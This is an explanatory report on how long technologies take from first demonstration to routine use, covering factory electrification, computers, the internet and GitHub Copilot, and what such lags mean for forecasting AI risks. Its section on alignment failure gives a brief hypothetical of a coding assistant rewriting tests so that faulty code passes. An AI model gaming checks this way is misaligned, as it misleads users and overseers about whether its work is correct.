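# The time between demonstrating an AI capability and using it routinely, and what it means for risk forecasts

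## What counts as demonstration, what counts as routine use, and how the lag is measured

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users. It usually takes years, often decades, and it starts only after somebody has shown that the technology works. Economists have studied how long this takes since the 1950s, because a machine that hardly anyone uses does little for productivity. It matters to people who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because some harms need only one capable system in one laboratory, while others need millions of people to rely on such systems every day.

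In computer programming, a single AI capability has many dates that could count as its demonstration or the start of its routine use. In 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a language model that writes code from a description in English. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, built an assistant called Copilot on top of it. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes Copilot as suggesting code and entire functions in real time. According to Ziegler's *GitHub Copilot research recitation*, nearly 300 GitHub employees used it in their daily work during an internal trial. GitHub opened a preview to outsiders in June 2021 and put the product on general sale a year later. Two further dates are when a tenth of all programmers use it and when half do.

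The demonstration date is the date on which a system first performs a stated task to a stated standard, whatever the cost and however closely people supervise it. The date depends on how the task is stated. The programmers in the 2023 trial had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as they could. Doing this with no programmer present is a different task from completing a short function, so the two would have separate demonstration dates.

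Internal use means use only within the organisation that built the system, whether before release or without any release. The release date is the first date outsiders can obtain or use the system, which for Copilot is the 2021 preview rather than the general sale. Routine use is ordinary, repeated use by a stated share of those who could use the technology, either 10% or 50%. The demonstration-to-routine lag is the number of years from the demonstration date to routine use, and it can be calculated only after choosing one of these shares.

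The start of routine use is the hardest of these to date. The large annual survey run by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, has asked about AI tools only since 2023, so it cannot date a threshold that programmers crossed earlier. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) lists further difficulties. Respondents choose to take part, and frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The 2025 figures count developers who use AI once a month or less as users, which is a weak sense of "routine". In 2026 Stack Overflow changed the question from tools "in your development process" to tools or agents "in your role at work". It also changed the question that identifies professional developers, so a jump or dip that year could come from the new wording of either question.

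Suppose a forecaster writes that AI able to run a software project alone will arrive in 2029. This could mean that one laboratory gets a single expensive run to work, or that half of all software teams routinely hand projects over to AI. For such routine use to happen in 2029, the demonstration would probably have to come much earlier.

### Alignment failure and exposure

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system acts on aims or habits that its developers and users did not intend. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what a person with bad intentions asks, and from lack of ability. A coding assistant that writes a faulty loop because it can do no better lacks ability, but if it rewrites the tests so that the faulty loop passes, that is an alignment failure.

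Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur. The unit depends on the technology: conversations, tasks, miles driven, or machine-years (one machine running for one year). Exposure matters because a system may have a flaw from the day its training ends, but nobody will notice it until the circumstances that trigger it occur while someone is looking.

As a minor example, Copilot sometimes reproduced passages from its training data word for word. Ziegler put the rate at roughly once every ten user-weeks. A single tester would wait ten weeks, on average, to see one case, while 300 colleagues would see about thirty in a week at the same rate. For a much rarer failure, even a company's whole staff may be too few, and nobody may see it until the tool is in mass use.

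Exposure depends on how much people use a tool as well as how many people use it. Ten thousand people who each try it once generate less exposure than a few hundred who work with it all day, and a developer can accumulate a lot of exposure before release by running many copies of a model internally. The variety of situations also matters, because a million near-identical tasks are unlikely to reveal a behavior that only an unusual request triggers.

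The history of accidents with older technologies can inform an estimate of when people discover harm, and of how much use it takes to discover it. But it is not evidence about when, or how often, an AI system comes to act on aims that nobody gave it. An electric motor that injures a worker may be defective or badly guarded, but it has no aims.

### The logistic curve

If one plots the share of possible users who have taken up a technology against time, the result is often an S: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat at the end. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

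share = S / (1 + exp(-k(t - m)))

Here t is the year. The saturation level S is the share at which use stops spreading, and it may be well below 100%. The midpoint m is the year the share reaches half of S. The rate k sets the steepness of the curve. While use is still rare, it grows by a factor of exp(k) each year. The function exp is the exponential, and ln, used below, is its inverse, the natural logarithm.

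To find when use reaches some fraction p of saturation, set the share equal to pS and solve for t:

t = m - ln((1 - p)/p) / k

For p = 10% the ratio (1 - p)/p is 9, so use reaches 10% of saturation ln 9 / k years before the midpoint. For p = 50% the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so t is the midpoint. The time from 10% to 50% of saturation is therefore ln 9 / k, or about 2.2/k. The curve is symmetric, so the climb from 50% to 90% takes equally long, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9 / k = ln 81 / k, or about 4.4/k.

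For a hypothetical tool with k = 0.4, early use grows by about 49% a year. Its midpoint falls 15 years after the demonstration date, and saturation is 80% of possible users. The time from 10% to 50% of saturation is 2.2/0.4, or 5.5 years. Use therefore reaches 10% of saturation 9.5 years after the demonstration, 50% after 15 years and 90% after 20.5 years.

Those are fractions of saturation, though, and a tenth of saturation is only 8% of possible users. The tool reaches a tenth of all possible users at 10.1 years and half of them at 16.3, a gap of just over 6 years. If saturation were 45%, it would never reach half of its possible users. A reported "10% to 50%" time can refer to percentages of saturation or of all possible users, so it is worth checking which.

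The formula also has no starting point. In the example, it gives a share of 0.2% for the year of the demonstration and smaller shares for earlier years, but never zero, so the demonstration date has to come from outside the curve. The midpoint comes 15 years after the demonstration, and the steep part starts after 9.5 of those years. The length of that wait can't be calculated from k alone.

The S-curve counts adopters, so a firm where one employee tries a chatbot counts the same as a firm that hands most of its programming to AI agents. It leaves out depth of use, meaning how much of an adopter's work depends on the technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) uses data on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and finds that the logistic pattern, which gives the S-curve its shape, fails once the measure includes depth. The S-curve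 is therefore a reasonable tool for dating when use reaches 10% or 50%, but a poor one for dating when adopters come to depend on the technology.

### Adoption lags across countries

The largest collections of lag estimates come from the economics of diffusion, where an adoption lag is the number of years from a technology's invention to its estimated arrival in a country, not to its routine use. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018) describes the measure as the date of first arrival.

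The method comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which defines the adoption lag as the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn found an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. They estimated arrival years from the shape of yearly totals, such as cars on the road or electricity generated, rather than from records of the first car or telephone in each country. In their model, use of a newly arrived technology grows quickly because each new version of the machine adds a lot to the few already there, and growth slows as versions accumulate. Once national income and a steady trend are accounted for, the logarithm of use in the model follows ln(t - T), where T is the year of arrival. This function rises steeply just after T and then flattens, so if growth is slowing sharply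 in one country and hardly at all in another, the technology must have reached the first country more recently.

Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier draft with more detail, dated the arrival of merchant steamships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lag was 25 years in the United States and 171 in Nigeria.

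The newest estimates come from economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) applies a later version of the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It reports a mean adoption lag of 41 years, close to the 42 years that *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) reports for 25 technologies. The estimates vary widely, with a tenth at 7 years or less and a tenth at 81 or more. Averages for individual technologies range from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 119 for steam and motor ships.

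| Technology | Event that starts the clock | Mean lag in years, Fink and colleagues | Mean lag in years, Comin and Hobijn (2008) | US lead over that 2008 mean, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | First commercial power station in New York, 1882 | 49 | 57 | 37 |
| Cars | First vehicle with an internal combustion engine, 1885 | 39 | 46 | 31 |
| Mobile phones | First call from a portable cellphone, 1973 | 14 | 15 | 5 |
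| Personal computers | First computer based on a microprocessor, 1973 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Internet | Introduction of the TCP/IP protocol, 1983 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

The middle columns are averages over countries, most of them poorer than the one where the technology began, so they don't measure the time a given society needs to take up a new technology. The last column shows how far ahead the United States was. Subtracting that lead gives an American lag of about 20 years for electricity, 8 for personal computers and 5 for the internet.

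Even these lags do not give dates of routine use, because an adoption lag is a parameter estimated by fitting a curve and need not match any date a historian would recognise. A 5-year lag for the internet puts its arrival in the United States in 1988, when only a small minority of Americans were online. By contrast, the estimated lag for electricity is 20 years, even though it is counted from the opening of a commercial power station in New York, when some Americans were already buying electricity.

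Comin and Mestieri partly fixed this problem by estimating how late a technology reached each country and how intensively the country used it afterwards. Over two centuries, the lags of rich and poor countries have converged while their intensity of use has diverged, so a technology can be present everywhere but routine in only a few places.

For AI delivered over the internet, arrival in a country may soon be too easy a test of adoption to be useful. Fink and colleagues note that the United States supplied more than 70% of generative AI traffic at launch and around 25% a month later. Measured by arrival, the adoption lag for much of the world was only weeks, but that is very weak evidence of how many people in those countries work with the tools every day.

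The estimates are also more reliable for personal computers and the internet than for older technologies. Fink and colleagues discarded any estimate that put adoption more than ten years before invention, and any that was not statistically significant. This left 1,275 of 2,233 pairs of country and technology, or 57%. They kept 63 of 64 estimates for personal computers and 43 of 45 for the internet, but only 73 of 118 for electricity and 49 of 139 for the telephone. Comin and Hobijn had earlier had the same problem, which they attributed to noisy data, wars and decolonisation, and records that begin long after the technology arrived.

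The WIPO paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies from after 2000, but this figure is best avoided because it doesn't match the results table. The table lists only two such technologies, 3G at 7 years and 4G at 2, which can't average 15. Those two lags also count everyone living within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone.

### From invention to a fifth of the peak

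Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, came closer to measuring ordinary use. They followed 13 innovations, including cars, cash machines, mobile phones, nuclear power and solar panels, from invention to what they call widespread commercialisation. A product reaches that point when the number in use first equals 20% of its peak or, for power stations, when installed capacity first equals 20% of its peak. They tracked each innovation in one early or leading national market, except for two that spread through many countries at once.

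The time from invention to widespread commercialisation ranged from 20 years for the flat-screen LCD television to 69 for the car, with a median of 32. The median was 18 years from invention to first sale and another 18 from first sale to widespread commercialisation (medians of parts need not add up to the median of the whole). Consumer products and other end-user goods had a median of 27 years and the four ways of generating electricity 43, but with so few cases the difference is only suggestive. Regulation can be the main influence on how long a technology takes. Efficient gas-fired power stations took 46 years in Britain, including 15 under a European restriction on burning gas for electricity, but only 5 years to go from market introduction to widespread commercialisation.

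Mobile phones in the United States allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. The figures in Comin and Hobijn imply an American adoption lag of about 10 years from 1973, which puts "arrival" at about 1983. Gross and colleagues give 1983 as the year of first sale and 1999 as the year of widespread commercialisation, so "arrival" in this case coincided with release, 16 years before mobile phones reached a fifth of the peak.

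On a logistic curve, 20% of saturation falls ln 4 / k years before the midpoint, so this endpoint sits between the 10% and 50% marks. The conversion is rough because the test counts products, not people. For example, Americans had 258 million household vehicles on the road in 2014, the highest number in the series, and first reached a fifth of that in 1954. Few people would say that driving became ordinary in America only then. Population and income kept growing, which raised the peak and moved the 20% mark later.

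### Three biases in the record

Every figure so far comes from a technology that succeeded. Gross and colleagues chose innovations in wide use and left out failures, partly because good data existed for the successes. Fink and colleagues likewise included only major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. These lags therefore measure how long a technology takes to spread if it does spread. A newly demonstrated AI capability may not spread, and a forecaster who applies a 32-year median to it implicitly assumes that it will. The forecast also needs a separate estimate of the chance that the capability never reaches 10% use.

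The choice of invention date can also change the measured lag by decades. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype in 1973, although Americans were driving electric cars around 1900. They date solar power from a silicon cell made at Bell Labs in 1954, although physicists had established the underlying effect in the 1870s. For 2G, 3G and 4G, they use the commercial launch, which came after the laboratory work was finished. Part of the apparent acceleration from old technologies to new ones therefore comes from dating the newer ones from a later stage of development. Measuring the lag from demonstration to routine use requires checking what each system could do on the chosen date.

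Finally, lags for recent technologies can look too short because those technologies are still spreading. Where a market is still growing, Gross and colleagues use the current number of products in place of the peak. If 100 million units are in use today and the true peak will be 300 million, the 20% mark is set at 20 million instead of 60 million, and the technology appears to reach it sooner than it did. One of their 13 cases, the LED lamp, had not reached the endpoint even with this low threshold, so its 24 years are a minimum. The problem is worse in the country data. If a technology from 2001 takes 41 years to reach a country, that arrival cannot have been observed yet, so the newest technologies in the data are bound to look fast.

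Even so, some of the acceleration is probably real. Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner after their invention, on average. The trend was almost the same for technologies invented before and after 1950, and most of the pre-1950 ones have had ample time to spread.

Unfinished spread is a particular problem for AI because most of the data come from the early part of the curve. While use is still rare, the logistic formula is almost identical to the exponential S × exp(k(t - m)). Doubling the saturation level S and moving the midpoint m later by ln 2 / k years, which is only 1.7 years when k = 0.4, therefore leaves the early values almost unchanged. With a few years of early survey data, researchers can estimate the growth rate k fairly well and still be unable to tell whether a tool will stop at 40% of its possible users or reach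 80%.

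## Electric motors in American factories, 1882 to 1929

About 35 years passed between the first use of an electric motor in an American factory and the time when motors accounted for half of the power driving factory machines. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York, the country's first commercial central power station, opened on 4 September 1882, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Most motors then delivered less than one horsepower, but Frank Sprague introduced reliable larger ones in 1885.

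The factory horsepower figures come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). They cover mechanical drive, the power that turns machines, and leave out lighting and heat.

| Year | All mechanical drive (thousand horsepower) | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5,848 | 16 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 9,853 | 475 | 4.8% |
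| 1909 | 18,563 | 4,582 | 25% |
| 1919 | 29,394 | 15,612 | 53% |
| 1929 | 43,158 | 33,844 | 78% |
| 1939 | 52,055 | 44,827 | 86% |

Interpolation between these years puts the 10% mark at about 1903 and the 50% mark at about 1918. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the start of the electrification era to 1894, much later than Edison's lamp, when electricity supplied about 1% of horsepower in the median manufacturing sector. It dates the end to 1929, when adoption plateaued, although the share rose slowly for another decade.

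| Starting point | Years to 10% (1903) | Years to 50% (1918) | Years to the plateau (1929) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's lamp, 1879 | 24 | 39 | 50 |
| Pearl Street, 1882 | 21 | 36 | 47 |
| First factory motor, 1883 | 20 | 35 | 46 |
| Sprague's larger motor, 1885 | 18 | 33 | 44 |
| 1% of horsepower in the median sector, 1894 | 9 | 24 | 35 |

Electrification took between 9 and 50 years, depending on which dates one picks. If the task is driving factory machinery, the best demonstration date is 1883, or 1885 if the motor has to be of a useful size. The date of the electric lamp doesn't fit because lighting is a different task. Motors had already begun to spread by 1894, so counting from then leaves out 11 years in which motors worked but hardly any factory had one. The country data show an American adoption lag of about 20 years. Counted from Pearl Street, that lag ends in 1902, close to the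 10% mark but 16 years before the 50% mark.

Early growth would also have misled a forecaster. A logistic curve through the 1889 and 1899 shares, with saturation at 100%, reaches 50% in 1909, nine years before the actual share did. The growth rate k fell from about 0.29 in the 1890s to 0.19 in the next decade and 0.12 in the one after that.

These are shares of horsepower, so a large mill counts for more than a small workshop. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) counts factories instead, using reports that North Carolina's manufacturers made to the state. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, much like the national share.

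### From one large motor to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a broken engine could stop the entire plant.

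The earliest electric factories kept their belts and pulleys and replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms this way. Even this limited change could save a small workshop money, because small steam engines were inefficient. Devine reports that engines of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while engines of 500 to 1,000 horsepower needed as little as 1.5. A large mill already had an efficient engine and gained little from a motor, unless it could get cheap power from a distant river.

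In the 1890s some factories moved to group drive, in which each motor turns a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, probably the first large plant to do so, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 separate shops. A manager could now stop one shop and leave the rest running. Devine puts the typical coal saving at 20% to 25%, but energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. The saving was therefore at most 0.75% of that cost, so it was a weak reason to rebuild a factory.

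Unit drive gives every machine its own motor and eliminates shafting. The US Government Printing Office was running presses this way by 1899. In a test there, 13 presses used 0.553 watt-hours per impression on group drive and 0.485 with individual motors. With only five presses running, group drive used more than 0.83 watt-hours per impression, while individual motors still used 0.485.

Saving energy turned out to be the smaller benefit of electric motors. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and enlarge one department without disturbing the others. They could also build single-storey factories with lighter walls, since the building no longer had to carry the shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers, who often got 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery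 and workers. These reports probably overstate the average gain, because they came from people pleased enough with their motors to talk about them at engineering meetings.

Unit drive was expensive to install. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same machines, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load, while a group motor had to meet only the average load of its machines. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their lines for individual motors. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer found it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions.

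The extra capacity inflates electricity's share of horsepower. Suppose two identical factories do the same work, one with a 100-horsepower steam engine and the other with individual motors that add up to 500 horsepower. Electricity does half the work but accounts for 83% of the horsepower. Part of that share's rise from 53% to 78% in the 1920s may therefore reflect the switch to unit drive in factories that already had electricity.

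Nobody collected full figures on which kind of drive factories used. Devine infers, partly from textbooks and engineers' debates, that unit drive became the most common kind only after the First World War. The average motor running on purchased power also shrank, from 9.3 horsepower in 1919 to 8.2 in 1929, which is consistent with small individual motors replacing larger shared ones. Unit drive thus has its own lag of 20 to 30 years, counted from its demonstration in the 1890s. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning line shafts with electric motors in the early 1960s. It would count as electrified in any survey of adopters, though its depth of use had hardly changed since the 1890s.

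### Working steam plants and the price of power

An owner with a sound steam engine compares the full cost of a new electric plant with only the running cost of the old one, because the money already spent on the engine, shafting and building cannot be recovered. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to this comparison. The comparison also explains why power companies found it easier to sell to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own power. The spread of electricity thus depended in part on the pace of industrial construction and how soon old plants wore out, neither of which had much to do with the quality of the motors.

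Damron finds evidence of several obstacles to electrification in North Carolina. Steam-powered factories were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, which Damron links to the money already sunk in existing equipment. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, which suggests that some owners could not raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made electrification more likely, but only within 30 kilometres.

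Distance mattered because there was no extensive grid. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, so an owner who wanted motors often had to buy a power plant as well. By 1919 factories bought the electricity for 57% of their motor capacity. Alternating current had made long-distance transmission economical, and steam turbines had made large central stations much cheaper per unit of output. David and Wright say electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially after adjusting for inflation. Some utilities provided expertise as well as electricity. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation work for free.

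Homes followed a similar path for partly different reasons. The economic historian Paul David put the share of American homes with electric light at 3% in 1899, when motors supplied just under 5% of factory horsepower. By 1929, Jovanovic and Rousseau report, nearly 70% of households were connected. Households had no steam engines to write off, but they needed wiring, a nearby power line and useful appliances, which became affordable only after about 1915. Farms were much slower to connect than towns. Only 10% had electricity by 1930, so farms took almost half a century after Pearl Street opened to reach 10% use.

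### Did the productivity gain wait for redesigned factories?

David argued in 1990 that electricity could do little for productivity until manufacturers redesigned their factories around it. He compared electricity to computers, which seemed to be adding little to output at the time, and writers on AI have since borrowed the argument.

The American record fits the claim well. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright find that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. They also find that output per unit of capital rose most where electrification had gone furthest, and that this correlation strengthened during the 1920s.

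Other things changed alongside electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and had more reason to economise on labour. Ford's assembly line was spreading in the same years. David and Wright themselves attribute the productivity surge to the combination of electrification and the new labour market. In the growth-accounting studies that Damron cites, electrification accounts for between a quarter and half of manufacturing productivity growth from 1919 to 1929.

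Comparisons with other countries help separate the effect of electricity from these American circumstances. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) found some support for David. Growth in output per worker sped up in the United States, Britain and Japan as electricity spread, though not in Germany. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) added France, measured electricity per worker, and found no general gain in productivity across the five countries. Ristuccia and Solomou also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, and found that the link between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best and often weak.

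This is strong evidence against the idea that electrification brings a productivity surge wherever it goes, but weaker evidence against David's narrower claim about rebuilt factories. For much of the period, American factories used three times as much electricity per worker as European ones, and by the mid-1930s the other countries had only reached the American level of 1920. Many factories in those countries may have had motors without the new layouts, in which case David would have predicted a small gain. But electricity per worker does not measure layout. Unless somebody counts redesigned factories directly, a defender of David's claim can always explain the lack of a surge by saying that the factories had not been redesigned.

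The timing within the United States is also open to dispute. The 2002 study dates the acceleration in output per worker to between 1906 and 1924, which would mean that it started while group drive was still normal and that part of the gain came before unit drive was common. However, the study estimates a smoothed trend, which can spread a sudden change over the surrounding years. Devine's ten-yearly figures suggest a much more abrupt change, with output per hour rising 12% from 1909 to 1919 and 72% from 1919 to 1929.

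Evidence from individual factories suggests that electrification had some real effect on productivity. Damron followed North Carolina cotton mills over time, which controls for fixed differences between mills, and found that those that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Extra capital and energy explain little of the rise in output per worker, and neither better products nor night shifts account for it. Reorganised work is a plausible remaining explanation, though the state's reports did not record floor plans. The lag of roughly 40 years between the first factory motor and the American productivity surge therefore describes one country fairly well, but it is a poor basis for assuming the same lag for other technologies.

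### Electrocutions, fires and the first wiring rules

People learned of electricity's physical dangers long before most factories used it. In 1881, two years before the first factory motor, George Lemuel Smith died in Buffalo after touching a generator that powered street lights. New York's fire insurers had written rules for electric-light wiring before the Pearl Street station opened in 1882. In October 1889, when electric motors supplied 0.3% of factory horsepower, a crowd in Manhattan saw John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, electrocuted among the overhead wires. The first National Electrical Code, a common set of American wiring rules, followed in 1897, when motors' share was still below 5%.

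These harms appeared early because they needed little exposure. One touch of a high-voltage wire could kill, and the cause was usually obvious. The factory curve also understates how exposed people were to these wires, since street lighting had put them above crowded pavements while factories still ran on steam.

Direct-current motors gave off sparks, which could start a fire in the lint-filled air of a textile mill. In 1893 General Electric offered a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, alternating-current motors that did not spark, and the owners accepted although the bid was the most expensive. Engineers had recognised the danger, and a remedy was on sale, about ten years before electric motors supplied 10% of factory horsepower.

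Electricity also removed some dangers. Fire could spread through the holes that let belts pass between floors, and many manufacturers paid lower fire-insurance premiums after they installed group drive. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how moving belts and shafts could catch a worker's sleeve or bootlace. At home, electric light replaced open flames that could set a house on fire and gas that could suffocate the people in it. IEEE's *Electric Light Teacher Background* (2018) describes this as a selling point. Counting only electrocutions and electrical fires would therefore overstate electricity's net harm.

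Other harms could become large only as electricity spread. A single factory with motors in 1883 could electrocute someone, but it could not noticeably change how a state's industry divided its income between workers and owners. David and Wright note that electrified production was vulnerable to disruption, which made reliable, long-serving workers more valuable to employers. Damron finds that in North Carolina, average pay rose in factories that electrified, but the best-paid workers gained more than the lowest-paid, and labour's share of output fell.

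## Computers and the internet

Half of employed Americans used a computer at work by about 1998, 27 years after the first microprocessor and 47 years after the first commercial computer. Half of American households had internet access by 2001. That was 32 years after engineers connected the first computers to the internet's predecessor, but only eight years after the first popular graphical browser. The internet spread faster partly because many people already had a computer to use it on.

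### From the mainframe to the home computer

In February 1946, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer that filled a large room. The U.S. Census Bureau's *53rd Anniversary of the UNIVAC Computer* (2004) calls UNIVAC I the first commercial computer. The Bureau bought it to help process the 1950 census and dedicated it on 14 June 1951. Jovanovic and Rousseau note that mainframes (large computers that many people share) predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election.

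Jovanovic and Rousseau start the era of information technology (IT) in 1971, when Intel introduced the 4004 microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on one chip. By then IT had reached a 1% share in the median sector, the threshold they also used to date the start of the electricity era to 1894. Apple, Commodore and Tandy began selling ready-built home computers in 1977, and IBM followed in 1981.

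The Census Bureau first asked a national sample about computers in October 1984. In the table below, the figures for computers at work up to 1997 come from Kominski and Newburger's *Access Denied* (1999). Later figures for work come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005). The household figures come from the Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010), except those for 1998, which come from Newburger's *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (2001).

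| Year | Workers using a computer at work | Households with a computer | Workers using the internet at work | Households with the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 24.6% | 8.2% | – | – |
| 1989 | 36.8% | 15.0% | – | – |
| 1993 | 45.8% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 1997 | 49.8% | 36.6% | – | 18.0% |
| 1998 | – | 42.1% | – | 26.2% |
| 2000 | – | 51.0% | – | 41.5% |
| 2001 | 53.3% | 56.3% | 38.3% | 50.4% |
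| 2003 | 55.5% | 61.8% | 41.7% | 54.7% |
| 2009 | – | – | – | 68.7% |

By interpolation, home computer adoption reached 10% at about the start of 1986 and 50% in 2000. Use at work passed 50% in about 1998, but it was already well above 10% when the surveys began. Extending a logistic curve back from the 1984 and 1989 figures gives a 10% date between 1975 and 1977, depending on the assumed saturation level. This is only a rough guess, but if it is right, a tenth of workers were using computers before most people could buy one.

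Computer use at work rose by less than 10 percentage points in the decade after 1993, which suggests a ceiling not far above half of all workers. In 2003 about 80% of managers and professionals used a computer at work, compared with 26% of production and transport workers. Among workers aged 25 and over who had not finished high school, the share was 16% in both 2001 and 2003. A forecaster who assumed in 1993 that every worker would eventually use a computer would have expected much faster growth over the next decade.

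Computer use reached 50% in schools sooner than in workplaces or homes. The share of pupils who used a computer at school rose from 28% in 1984 to 46% in 1989 and 61% in 1993, passing 50% around the end of 1990. A whole class can share one machine, so pupils could use computers at school long before their families could afford one.

### Why computers spread more slowly than electricity

Jovanovic and Rousseau find that, relative to consumer prices, the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century, while the quality-adjusted price of computers fell by a factor of about 10,000 after 1960. Yet IT took longer than electricity to spread through industry. Growth in electricity's share of factory horsepower stopped accelerating by about 1905, 11 years into the electricity era. Growth in IT's share of the capital stock kept accelerating until about 1997, 26 years into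 the IT era, and the share was still below a tenth in the early 2000s.

One of their explanations is that falling prices gave firms a reason to wait. A 10,000-fold fall over 40 years is about 21% a year, so a $10,000 computer would cost about $7,900 a year later. Ignoring interest, a firm should buy now only if the machine will earn it more than $2,100 in that year. If computer prices fell only as fast as electricity prices did, waiting a year would save about $240, and most firms with any use for the machine would buy it at once.

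Another explanation is that people had to learn how to use computers, which Jovanovic and Rousseau think was probably the main barrier to using one at home. Electricity companies had trouble reaching farms, but anyone in a wired house could switch on a lamp. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2018) reports that 59% of adults who used a computer at home in 1984 were learning how to use it.

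IT also spread less evenly across industries than electricity, which reached all manufacturing industries at about the same time. By 1975 IT made up more than 5% of the capital stock in the leading tenth of industries, while some others did not adopt it substantially until after 1985.

How much more slowly IT spread than electricity depends heavily on the measure. Motors can supply all of a factory's horsepower, but computers can't make up all of a firm's capital, which includes buildings and vehicles. The gap nearly disappears if we use the share of workers using computers, which reached 50% about 27 years after 1971, while motors took 24 years from 1894 to reach half of factory horsepower. Jovanovic and Rousseau themselves find that households adopted home computers about as quickly as they had adopted electricity. The price comparison is also rough, because the price of a kilowatt-hour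 doesn't reflect improvements in motors and appliances.

### Solow's productivity paradox

In July 1987, when about 31% of American workers used a computer at work, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark gave economists a puzzle they called the productivity paradox. According to figures in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), output per hour in American business grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. Computers can hardly have started the slowdown, since Jovanovic and Rousseau date its beginning to more than a decade before the microprocessor. The puzzle was why so much spending on computers had done so little to reverse the slowdown.

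David sorted economists' answers into three groups. Some said the statistics measured new and improved products poorly. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers or exaggerated how much firms were spending on them. Daniel Sichel, for instance, calculated that hardware and software added only about 0.26 percentage points to annual output growth between 1987 and 1993, although the amount of hardware was growing by about 17% a year. David favoured the third answer, which he had drawn from electric motors. He expected large gains, but only after decades of reorganisation.

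In the decade after 1995, output per hour in the United States grew about twice as fast as in the previous two decades, and many economists considered the productivity paradox resolved. Growth slowed again from about 2005, which revived the argument that the gains from computers had been modest or temporary. David's theory and Sichel's arithmetic both predict a late surge, in Sichel's case because computers contribute more to growth as they become a larger part of the capital stock. This makes it hard to distinguish the two explanations using national figures.

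Studies of individual organisations are more useful here, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb review several in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity benefits of IT took several years to appear, and attributed this to the difficulty of developing new ways of working. David Dranove and colleagues found that after hospitals adopted electronic medical records, costs eventually fell in cities with many health-IT workers. Where such workers were scarce, costs were still substantially higher six years after adoption, and the hospitals had seen little benefit.

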